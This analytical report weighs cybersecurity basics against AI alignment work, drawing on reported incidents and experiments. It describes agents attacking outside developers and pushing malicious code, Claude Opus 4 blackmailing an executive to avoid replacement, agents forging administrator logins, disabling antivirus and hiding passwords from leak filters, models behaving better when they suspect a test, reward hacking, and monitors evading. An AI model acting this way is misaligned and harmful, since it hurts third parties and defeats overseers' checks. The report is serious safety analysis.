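The result also depends on what one counts. Anthropic's incidents comprised seven runs and the UK institute's ten, so correct configuration would have stopped 7 of those 17 runs, or 41%. Including the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face raises the figure to 707 of 717, or 99%. The incidents also aren't independent, since four of the seven came from one partner's test environments and two of the most serious involved Mythos 5.

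All of the incidents happened in hacking tests with model-side safeguards off. The models also had unusual instructions to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in normal use. The number of incidents is therefore weak evidence about agents that handle invoices or hospital records, because those agents have safeguards but also legitimate access to valuable systems.

Nobody knows how many incidents are missing from the table. The January case stayed hidden for about seven months, and the victims Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. The UK institute has checked about 40,000 of its old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. An initial scan by METR (2026) found no sign that agents had hacked third parties during its evaluations. But many other companies and universities test capable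 models, and they may not have checked for such incidents. The Decoder notes that a METR report from May documented 44 incidents in which agents at leading developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including sandbox escapes and attempts to cover their tracks.

None of the seven incidents came close to a catastrophe. The known damage consists of intrusions, some stolen or deleted data, and cleanup costs. The incidents show how small accidents happen in tests, but a much larger accident could have different causes.

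### What outside experts conclude

Security specialists mostly blame containment. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, said the Hugging Face break-in was more about containment than about the attacker, and saw the same lessons in Anthropic's first three cases. He argued that the fundamentals defenders have relied on for three decades still decide the outcome. The software developer Simon Willison found the UK result "entirely unsurprising" because the institute had opened internet access and disabled the classifiers. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* stresses that no model had decided to break out.

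This argument is hard to fault for tests. A test of hacking ability can usually run offline, and sealing it protects outsiders however the model behaves. The argument is less convincing for agents in ordinary use, which often need the internet to do their jobs. The UK test resembles ordinary use more than Anthropic's tests do, because somebody gave the agent internet access for a good reason and it misused that access. If experts now find it unsurprising that a capable model with an open connection attacks outsiders, that is also a reason to want better-behaved models.

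Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, puts more emphasis on the models and calls what they did "genie behavior". The comparison fits, since a genie grants a wish without caring about the side effects. AISI (2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, holds that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves, but also that alignment failures contributed to the incident. Anthropic largely agrees, and argues that Claude should behave well even when other safeguards fail.

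Some analysts doubt that the incidents are significant. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether the disclosure was a real worry or marketing, and a Constellation analyst joked that Anthropic was boasting of three victims to OpenAI's one. Developers benefit when people think their models are powerful, but that motive fits the July announcement better than the September assessment, in which Anthropic withdrew an explanation more favorable to its model and admitted mistakes in training it.

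The suspicion is a good argument for outside investigators, and The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent inquiries into the root causes of such incidents. These would cover the test conditions and safeguards as well as the model's behaviour. The investigation at OpenAI by Wijk and colleagues was narrower and left out the safeguards. For most entries in the table's configuration column, the only evidence is the account of the organisation that made the mistake.

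## Experiments on alignment: what it changes in model behaviour

A model that stayed within its limits would have prevented all seven of the documented test incidents, but this matters only if alignment work can produce such a model. The question for alignment work, as for patching and multi-factor login, is how much harm it measurably prevents. Field records can't answer this, because nobody keeps statistics on attacks that well-trained models never made. Researchers can instead put several models through the same situation, change one detail at a time, and count how often each model misbehaves. They have to simulate the situation so that nobody gets hurt, but models increasingly detect the simulation.

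### Replaying the UK incident

The most detailed experiment of this kind started from the UK institute's July incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to know whether the model would have stopped if it had known more about its victim. A long agent run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the surrounding software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued from this edited summary for up to 50 turns, while another AI system made up plausible responses to its commands.

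The experiment had 25 trials at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. The clarifications made no difference to how often Mythos 5 attacked. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in every trial.

In separate trials, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer. With about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. So it could draw the right conclusion when asked, but this had no visible effect on its behaviour.

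An instruction worked much better than the facts had. When the researchers also added a section to the summary that said "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 trials. They find those three cases worrying, and they are right to, but the fall from 25 is also large, and it came from a few added words. It still would not make the model safe to run in large numbers. If each run independently has a 12% chance of ignoring the instruction, the chance that at least one of ten runs ignores it is

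1 − 0.88^10 ≈ 72%.

With only 25 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

The institute's explanation is that Mythos 5 reached whatever conclusion let it carry on with its task, the same biased reasoning that Anthropic had found in its own incidents. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that were no evidence either way. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was planted bait, though many human programmers keep such a file. It also treated the project's match with the theme of the exercise as suspicious, though it had found the project by searching for that theme. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid reason, all favouring the view that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Claude models gave fewer of these reasons, so lack of ability probably doesn't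 explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they could not test this because they had no access to the training process.

Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Of the seven in the main comparison, six often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would hurt a real person. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. But the size of the inconsistency depends on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

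### Why the newer models' scores are hard to read

The institute also built 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the incident was a fluke. In each one, the model gets a hacking exercise with a named target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it did not.

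| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
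| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 refrained from attacking mostly because it expected to fail, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. OpenAI's next two models did attack more often. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, since about three quarters of its runs ended early because they ran out of space.

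Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% or less for the three that followed it. It would be natural to credit better alignment training. But Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and its successors raised it far more often. A model may behave well because it suspects that someone is checking. Its overall score mixes two kinds of run:

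overall rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it does not),

where s is the share of runs in which it suspects a test. Suppose an old model never suspects anything and attacks in 60% of runs. A new one suspects a test in 90% of runs and never attacks in those, but still attacks in 60% of the others. Its overall rate is 0.1 × 60% = 6%. The score has improved tenfold, yet in a real job that raised no suspicion the new model would be exactly as dangerous as the old one.

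The same formula suggests that some of the improvement is real. For Mythos 5.1 to reach 0.3% through suspicion alone, it would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs. That is possible, because models do not write down everything that affects their behaviour, but it is a strong assumption.

In another test, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Mythos 5.1 had scored only 0.3% on a different test of going out of bounds, so a model's misconduct rate should be quoted with the test it came from.

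The newer models in Anthropic's test took harmful actions only after correctly writing that their environment was simulated. A model may behave better than usual if it thinks its conduct is being examined, but worse if it thinks its victims are imaginary. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of the UK runs that the responses to its commands were fabricated, so its 32% result may overstate how often it would act the same way towards real people. However, Mythos 5 also wrote that its victims were imaginary when they were real.

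XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the newer models' better behaviour. Anthropic has some evidence for training, but the institute seems right to be cautious, because its experiment was not designed to separate the two causes.

### The 2025 blackmail study and what newer models do

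Models before Mythos 5 had this problem too. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., Anthropic, June 2025) tested 16 models from several developers as email agents at a fictional company. In one scenario, the agent learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. In other scenarios, agents leaked confidential documents to a competitor.

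The researchers knew of no real case like this and had arranged the story so that blackmail was nearly the only way for the agent to avoid replacement. They also asked Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% when it concluded that it was being tested.

These models have since been superseded. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, almost never resorted to blackmail in the same scenarios, though it was also much quicker to say that it was being tested. To estimate how much this awareness explained the improvement, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the activity inside the model linked to recognising tests. Misconduct rose somewhat, but generally not above the level of the earlier models. Test awareness therefore accounted for part of the improvement, but probably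 not all of it.

Audits of later models have mostly looked for less obvious forms of betrayal. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no sabotage, but the models could tell tests from real use when asked. UK AISI later reported that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 began any sabotage unprompted, but gave the same warning about test awareness. Mythos Preview was about twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage already under way.

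These results fit the incidents of 2026 fairly well. The common failure among current models is doing too much for their employers and harming outsiders in the process. There is little sign that they turn against their employers, as the agents in the blackmail study did.

### Ordinary business agents

All the known test incidents began with an instruction to hack something, so they don't show whether an agent doing office work would behave the same way. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, published in March 2026, describes three experiments in a simulated company whose agents had routine jobs and no instructions to attack anything.

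In one experiment, a user asked for the name of the next chief executive, which appeared only in a restricted document. The agent searching the company's internal website was refused access and reported this. Its supervisor, a second agent whose instructions included "Do not take no for an answer!", made up a story about a furious board and ordered it to exploit every vulnerability. The first agent then found a secret key in the website's source code, used it to forge an administrator's login, and fetched the document.

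The other two experiments began with a malicious user. An agent that ran a backup server found an administrator's password in a script and used it to switch off the antivirus software that was blocking a download. Two agents that wrote social media posts got a password past a leak filter, in one case by hiding it in invisible characters. In both experiments the agents usually refused, but Irregular gives no rates and does not name the models, so the experiments show that such behaviour can happen, but not how often.

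The company had made basic security mistakes. Somebody had left an administrator's password in a file the agent could read, written a secret key into the website's code, and given a document containing login details to agents whose job was to publish things. Correcting each mistake would have closed the route the agents took, which makes it hard to accept Irregular's argument that the company had done everything right by conventional standards and its defences still failed. The instructions were also unwise, although plenty of real companies write similar ones because pressure makes agents finish more tasks.

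The first experiment is the strongest part of the work because the user had no bad intentions and the pressure came from another agent. In related research, Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. An audit that tests one agent at a time could miss problems that arise when agents interact.

### What training can change

The best evidence that training reduces misconduct comes from testing the same model before and after training. Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained two OpenAI models to reason, before acting, about a short set of rules against covert action, such as lying to the user or secretly breaking a rule. Across 26 kinds of test, most of them unlike the training tasks, the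 rate of covert action by one of the models, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

That is a reduction of 97%, close to the figure for multi-factor login on a single account. But the trained models also wrote more often that they were being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness lowered the rate. So the true effect of the training is smaller than 97%, by an unknown amount.

Training can also make a model's behaviour worse. Anthropic showed this by deliberately training a large model on 80 of the company's own training tasks that were open to reward hacking. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models did anything as severe. Test awareness is a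 weaker objection here because the comparison model faced the same artificial scenarios.

If bad training tasks produce reckless agents, finding and removing those tasks is a safety measure, though a rather mundane one. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken setups. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. This work counts as alignment because it shapes what the model tries to do, but in practice it is a lot like software patching, with a backlog that grows faster than staff can clear it.

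Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduces biased reasoning on a held-out test. It offers this as a possible reason why Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better, but could not identify a single cause of Mythos 5's behaviour.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of whether AI agents could do some of this work. The agents were given ten known failures in small open-weight models, including deception. They proposed training methods, tested them and used the results to propose better ones. A method had to reduce the failure without making the model less capable in general.

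They succeeded to a significant degree on all ten. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's starting score and a safe one. If a model had deceived its user in 40 of 100 tests and the goal was zero, closing 85% of the gap would reduce that number to 6. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

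For comparison, 28 experienced researchers worked on the same problems for up to eight hours each, and their methods closed 20% of the deception gap. According to Anthropic, giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results. Eight hours is a short time for a training experiment, though, and the agents could run through many more rounds of trial and error. The comparison shows that automated search is good at this kind of problem, but it is weak evidence of what the same people would achieve in six months.

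A more serious limit is that the method needs a score to improve, and somebody had already described each failure and built a test for it. It could not have been used on Mythos 5's recklessness before July, because Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of anything that severe. A model 4.7 times the size of a small one is also still far smaller than a leading one. Still, if the results carry over, known failures should take much less work to fix, and the ability to notice new ones will be the scarce skill.

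### Monitors and interpretability

Monitors catch misconduct that training has not removed. Anthropic tested several against the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers that supervise Claude Code when it works unattended would have stopped two of the three. These are good results, but Anthropic built the live monitors after the incidents and with them in mind, so they may be less reliable against a different kind of failure.

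The Mythos 5 incident showed that a model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor that relies on it. Interpretability research may avoid this problem because it studies the numbers inside a model as it runs, and so does not depend on what the model writes.

When Anthropic applied such methods to the Mythos 5 incident, it found weak signs that some of the model's statements did not match its internal state, or were more confident than that state warranted. These signs can help investigators after an incident but are too weak to be the main defence against future incidents.

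For years, the most ambitious goal of interpretability research was to explain fully how a neural network produces its behaviour. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from that goal to work that researchers can check on today's models. Among his examples was the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, in which a simple intervention on the model's internal activity had proved more useful than complex methods. The change is mostly good news for the next three years, because it moves skilled people onto problems likely to yield results sooner. But the team is also admitting that one of the main methods researchers hoped to use to inspect a model's aims directly will not be ready soon.

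### What can pay off within three years

Alignment work can reduce near-term harm from failures that someone can observe. Developers can already train against misconduct they know how to measure, fix the tasks that teach it, and run monitors that block it. Audits before release can also help, although they missed the worst behaviour of 2026.

Researchers are much further from being able to show that a more capable model has no hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three found it, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. But the teams knew that there was something to find. When an auditor finds nothing in an ordinary model, the model may have no hidden aim, or the search may have missed one.

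More testing of the same kind does not solve this. Opus 5.5 delivered no malicious code in 300 UK runs. A rough statistical rule for zero failures in n independent runs puts the upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence, at

3 / n = 3 / 300 = 1%.

That would still be far too high for a company that runs thousands of agents. A hundred times as many tests would lower the limit to 0.01%, but only for situations like those tested, and only if the model behaves the same when it suspects a test. Anthropic admitted in its risk report on Mythos Preview that it had made errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged these errors tolerable for that model but wrote that the same standard would not be enough for more capable models.

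The evidence for alignment work and the evidence for security basics have roughly opposite strengths. The 99% figure for multi-factor login came from real accounts under real attack, but not from an experiment. Alignment researchers can run controlled experiments, but these use simulated victims and usually only hundreds of runs. The multi-factor login figure fell to about 29% for whole firms, and nobody has measured the equivalent drop for alignment between a simulated test and a year of ordinary use.

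There have been too few catastrophes to show whether security basics or alignment research prevents them. Alignment results also go out of date faster than security results. A second login step does the same job in 2026 as it did in 2022, but within months Opus 4's 96% blackmail rate was a poor guide to the next generation of Claude models.

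## Expert judgement and a model of where the next unit of effort should go

There have been so few AI catastrophes that the remaining evidence is what informed people expect to happen. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and government agencies collected many opinions, mostly about how likely various AI disasters are. None of the surveys and assessments discussed here compared how much harm security basics and alignment work would prevent. Making that comparison from the forecasts also requires estimates of how well each remedy works, and a simple model can show which of those estimates matter most.

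### What 272 experts expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, is the largest survey that divides AI risk by cause. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, read each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their estimates. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed the three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks.

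For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", started at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Its financial threshold is 100 times the one this comparison uses for a near-term catastrophe, and its death threshold is tens of thousands of times as high. The experts did this twice, first assuming no new AI-specific measures and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 for the three risks most relevant to this question.

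| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |

The relative reductions are almost the same, so these experts don't seem to have thought misuse much easier to reduce than misalignment. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so one expert may have imagined better patching while another imagined better training. They say they did not ask the experts which measures would work. They list alignment techniques and the security of model weights together when they discuss what developers could do.

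These probabilities can't be treated as shares of total risk because the categories overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, so a single AI-designed virus could count both there and under weapons. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also defines "AI security vulnerabilities and attacks" as a separate category, although exploiting such a vulnerability could cause several of the other harms.

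The absolute numbers are probably too high. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk probably worry about it more than most people, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. The financial threshold may also account for much of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, since an attack can cost $100 billion without killing anybody.

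### Forecasters' odds and the causes they expect

A second group of forecasts uses a threshold much closer to the one here. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel launched with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Participants estimated the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public.

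Experts and superforecasters also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Combining the medians gives roughly

0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 16%

for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Multiplying medians is crude, and the survey closed a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, but these are the best available odds for something like a near-term catastrophe.

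The causes forecasters expected are more useful for setting priorities. The most common answers were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

Infrastructure errors don't fit neatly into any of the four pathways. Suppose an AI system that balances the load on a utility's power grid miscalculates during a heatwave and blacks out a city. Nobody attacked the grid, and the system was following its instructions as well as it could, so alignment work would help only a little. Least privilege could limit how much of the grid the system controlled, but the most obvious remedies are thorough testing and an operator who can take over. If the forecasters are right about this cause, part of the near-term risk lies outside the dispute between security and alignment.

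Another Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, comes closest to asking about remedies. In it, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain levels of ability. That estimate fell back to about 0.4% with mandatory screening of DNA orders and strong safeguards on models whose weights stay private. Those two measures are neither cybersecurity basics nor alignment work, though keeping weights private depends on security.

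### Official assessments

Governments' assessments describe the same risks but mostly avoid probabilities. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 30 countries backed, puts cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, but does not rank them by likelihood. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades evidence and severity separately, and describes the evidence for cyberattacks and fraud as strong. It draws on an OECD incident database, which favours frequent harms over rare, very large ones.

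The UK's cyber agency, the NCSC, gives probabilities in standard phrases. On the government scale it uses, "likely" means roughly 55% to 75% and "highly likely" 80% to 90%. The agency makes forecasts to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* and in its annual review. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that the agency considers it highly likely that by then attackers will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their hacking. The agency expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without much changing their aims, according to its report *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026).

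This outlook favours the basics. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways: attacks on internet-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and abuse of remote-access services. In the lecture summarised by RUSI, Richard Horne said that significant incidents still happen "because the fundamentals are not in place", and that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale.

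However, an agency that defends British networks mainly sees people attacking them. Its forecasts are good evidence about hackers misusing AI, but they offer little evidence about AI agents acting against their instructions and none about biology.

Scientists who set research priorities haven't chosen between the two kinds of work either. For cyber misuse, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tools for patching critical infrastructure faster, harder tests of models' hacking ability, and monitoring of groups of agents. It lists these priorities together and doesn't estimate how much harm each would prevent.

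### Five views on where effort should go

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving and later joined Anthropic, treats information security as one of several worthwhile interventions, along with alignment research, standards and monitoring, and AI companies that are successful and careful. Each can help even if the others fail, so he sees no need to decide which is best and thinks most people should choose by personal fit. A few excellent security people could make stealing a model slow and unreliable even for a state, and a delay of some months could matter a great deal.

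Karnofsky does think the best case for alignment research is better than the best case for security. A cheap alignment method that kept working on far more capable systems could largely solve the problem of misaligned AI, although he thinks this is unlikely to come soon. His argument concerns AI at about human level and beyond, and by security he mainly means protecting the models themselves, so it gives little support for patching hospital software.

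In its career advice, 80,000 Hours argues that AI safety organisations lack people with security experience, so one more experienced engineer can achieve a lot. Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving reaches a similar view in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, which names five neglected problems, including protecting weights and detecting AI systems that run without permission. Chaver leaves critical infrastructure off the list because it already has funding and attention. Both 80,000 Hours and Chaver recommend work that is mostly harder and more specialised than security basics.

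In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan emphasise societal resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and accidents, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They accept that AI will be transformative and keep improving quickly, but expect people and organisations to determine how fast its effects arrive. Resilience includes backups, patched systems and screening of DNA orders. But slow organisations are also slow to defend themselves. A hospital that takes years to adopt AI may take as long to replace its old servers, while a criminal gang can adopt a new model in an afternoon.

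Others expect misaligned models to outgrow ordinary security. Chaver lists among the reasonable objections to security work that a truly superintelligent system would evade any protection, so only its aims would matter. The Zero Energy result makes this objection more plausible than it was a year ago, although ordinary network controls did stop one of OpenAI's agents in July until it found a way around them. How much the objection matters for near-term risk depends on when models reach that level. If that takes ten years, security can provide most of the risk reduction for the next three.

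Some sceptics, including people who work in computer security, think secrecy achieves little. AI researchers have traditionally published their best ideas, so rivals rarely needed to steal them, and open-weight models now follow the leaders within months. This argument was stronger when the leading companies published more of their methods. It is still fairly persuasive as a case that guarding models from competitors has little value, but it is irrelevant to whether a test environment should be able to reach the internet.

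### The model

Much of this disagreement comes down to two kinds of estimate: how much of the risk comes through each pathway, and how much of each pathway a programme would prevent. Multiplying and adding gives the effect of the programme:

risk removed = sum over pathways of (share of total risk × fraction prevented)

A more serious precedent is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which divides hacking into nine scenarios. It uses threat intelligence and past cases to estimate the risk of each scenario without AI, then uses benchmark scores and nine experts' judgements to estimate how much AI adds. Language models supplied further estimates, which one expert checked for implausible values. The paper covers only misuse by hackers, and it estimates how much AI increases the risk, not how much a remedy would reduce it.

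The version here is much cruder, and **all its numbers are invented**. It puts insiders together with theft, and leaves out infrastructure errors.

| Pathway | Share of risk | Basics prevent | Alignment prevents | Removed by basics | Removed by alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | 50% | 40% | 10% | 20 | 5 |
| Theft and insiders | 20% | 50% | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| Agents acting against instructions | 30% | 50% | 50% | 15 | 15 |
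| **Total** | 100% | | | **45** | **20** |

The last two columns are in percentage points of total risk. On these numbers, basics remove more than twice as much risk as alignment.

Someone who worries mainly about agents would start from different numbers. Suppose agents make up 80% of the risk, misuse 15% and theft 5%, and basics prevent only 10% of agent risk because capable models get around them. With the other estimates unchanged, basics remove

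15 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.5 + 80 × 0.1 = 16.5 points,

and alignment removes

15 × 0.1 + 5 × 0 + 80 × 0.5 = 41.5 points.

### Which assumptions reverse the order

The second example changes two assumptions at once, and neither change alone puts alignment ahead. If agents make up 80% of the risk but basics still prevent half of agent risk, basics remove 48.5 points and alignment 41.5. If basics prevent only 10% of agent risk but the shares stay as in the table, basics remove 33 points and alignment 20. So a person can think that agents are the main danger, or that capable models will defeat ordinary security, and still put basics first. Alignment comes out ahead only for people who hold both views strongly enough.

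How much is enough? Let *a* be the share of risk that comes from agents, and *b* the fraction of it that basics prevent. Keep misuse and theft in the table's ratio of five to two. For each unit of misuse and theft risk, basics then remove about 0.36 more than alignment does, and for each unit of agent risk, alignment removes 0.5 − *b* more than basics. Alignment is ahead when

*a* × (0.5 − *b*) > 0.36 × (1 − *a*).

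| Agent risk that basics prevent | Share of agents above which alignment is ahead |
|---|---|
| 50% | never |
| 30% | 64% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 0% | 42% |

Even if basics were useless against agents, alignment would need agents to account for more than two fifths of the risk.

People could agree completely about how good alignment research is and still disagree about priorities, because the comparison also depends on how much of the risk comes from agents and how much of that basics would prevent. With the table's shares, even a perfect alignment programme that prevented every agent from misbehaving would remove 35 points of risk, fewer than the 45 from basics. If agents accounted for 80% of the risk and basics prevented only a tenth of agent risk, alignment would need to prevent just 19% of agent risk to come out ahead.

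The 40% figure for misuse does not distinguish between hacking and biology. Suppose 30 of the 50 points of misuse risk are biological, and basics prevent none of that. Basics then remove 8 points of misuse risk instead of 20, and 33 points in total. If they also prevent only 10% of agent risk, the total falls to 21, almost level with alignment's 20, even though agents are still only 30% of the risk. In that case, DNA screening should have its own row. If it prevented 60% of the biological risk, it would remove 18 points, close to either programme, and probably at far lower cost.

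The sceptics' point about secrecy changes less. If preventing theft were worthless, basics would lose 10 points and still lead by 35 to 20.

The test incidents support a fairly high value for *b* at present, because correct configuration would have stopped most of them. But *b* is probably lower in ordinary use, where agents need wider access, and it will probably fall as models improve. A three-year forecast should therefore use a lower value, though nobody has measured how much lower.

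The two programmes also overlap. If they work independently, then using the table's numbers, 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of agent risk remains after both, and together they remove 55.5 points, not the 65 obtained by adding their separate reductions. Alignment would then remove only 10.5 more points once basics are in place, and basics would remove 35.5 more once alignment is in place.

### Current spending and the next dollar

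The model so far compares whole programmes. The next unit of effort needs a separate comparison because the two fields differ enormously in size. The research firm Gartner forecast that organisations would spend about $240 billion on information security in 2026. ISC2, a professional association, estimated the world's cybersecurity workforce at about 5.5 million in 2024.

Stephen McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, a broader category than alignment. Companies don't publish what they spend on alignment, and outside funding is small by comparison. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million for technical safety research, and the UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million alignment fund. If each of the 600 workers costs $500,000 a year, an invented figure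 that leaves out most computing costs, the field spends $300 million a year. Another $100 million would then increase spending on technical AI safety by a third, but would increase cybersecurity spending by 0.04% if it went there instead.

That comparison exaggerates the contrast, since most of the $240 billion protects ordinary companies from ordinary criminals. Chaver estimates that only about 120 people have significantly advanced AI infrastructure security with the worst risks in mind, equal to perhaps 40 to 60 working full time. This field is less than a tenth the size of technical AI safety. Chaver also counts roughly 150 to 200 other people who work on protecting critical infrastructure from AI-enabled attacks, though the count may have missed private work.

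The next table divides the 45 points from the first example by who applies the basics, AI developers or everyone else, and adds invented costs.

| Programme | Cost | Points removed | Points per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basics at AI developers and testers | $1 billion | 15 | 1.5 |
| Basics at hospitals, utilities and suppliers | $50 billion | 30 | 0.06 |
| Alignment work | $2 billion | 20 | 1.0 |

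Taken as a whole, security basics remove more than twice as much risk as alignment research, but less than a tenth as much per dollar. Basics at AI developers remove the most per dollar, with alignment second. That ranking is fragile, because alignment would lead if it cost half as much. Both are much further ahead of basics at other organisations, and some gap of that kind is likely to be real, since perhaps a few dozen organisations build or test the most capable models, while attackers could target millions.

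Securing everyone else is still worthwhile because it also prevents ordinary crime. Constantin reports that the NCSC cites government research estimating that malicious cyber activity costs UK organisations £14.7 billion a year. A hospital has reason to patch its servers even if no AI catastrophe happens, so much of the $50 billion should come from budgets outside AI safety.

Returns also diminish within each row. At a developer, the first million dollars might pay for checking that no test environment can reach the internet, which would have prevented several of this year's incidents. The hundredth million might buy special hardware to protect against state spies, which does little about the other pathways. Alignment money is likewise most effective when spent on failures researchers can already measure.

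### People and time

Money can move between the fields more easily than people can. 80,000 Hours says a security professional can pick up the necessary AI background much faster than an AI specialist can learn security, and advises experienced people to start applying for jobs immediately. The worst shortages are in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. Chaver also finds a shortage of mid-career security engineers, especially those who have worked at leading AI companies, large cloud providers or national security agencies.

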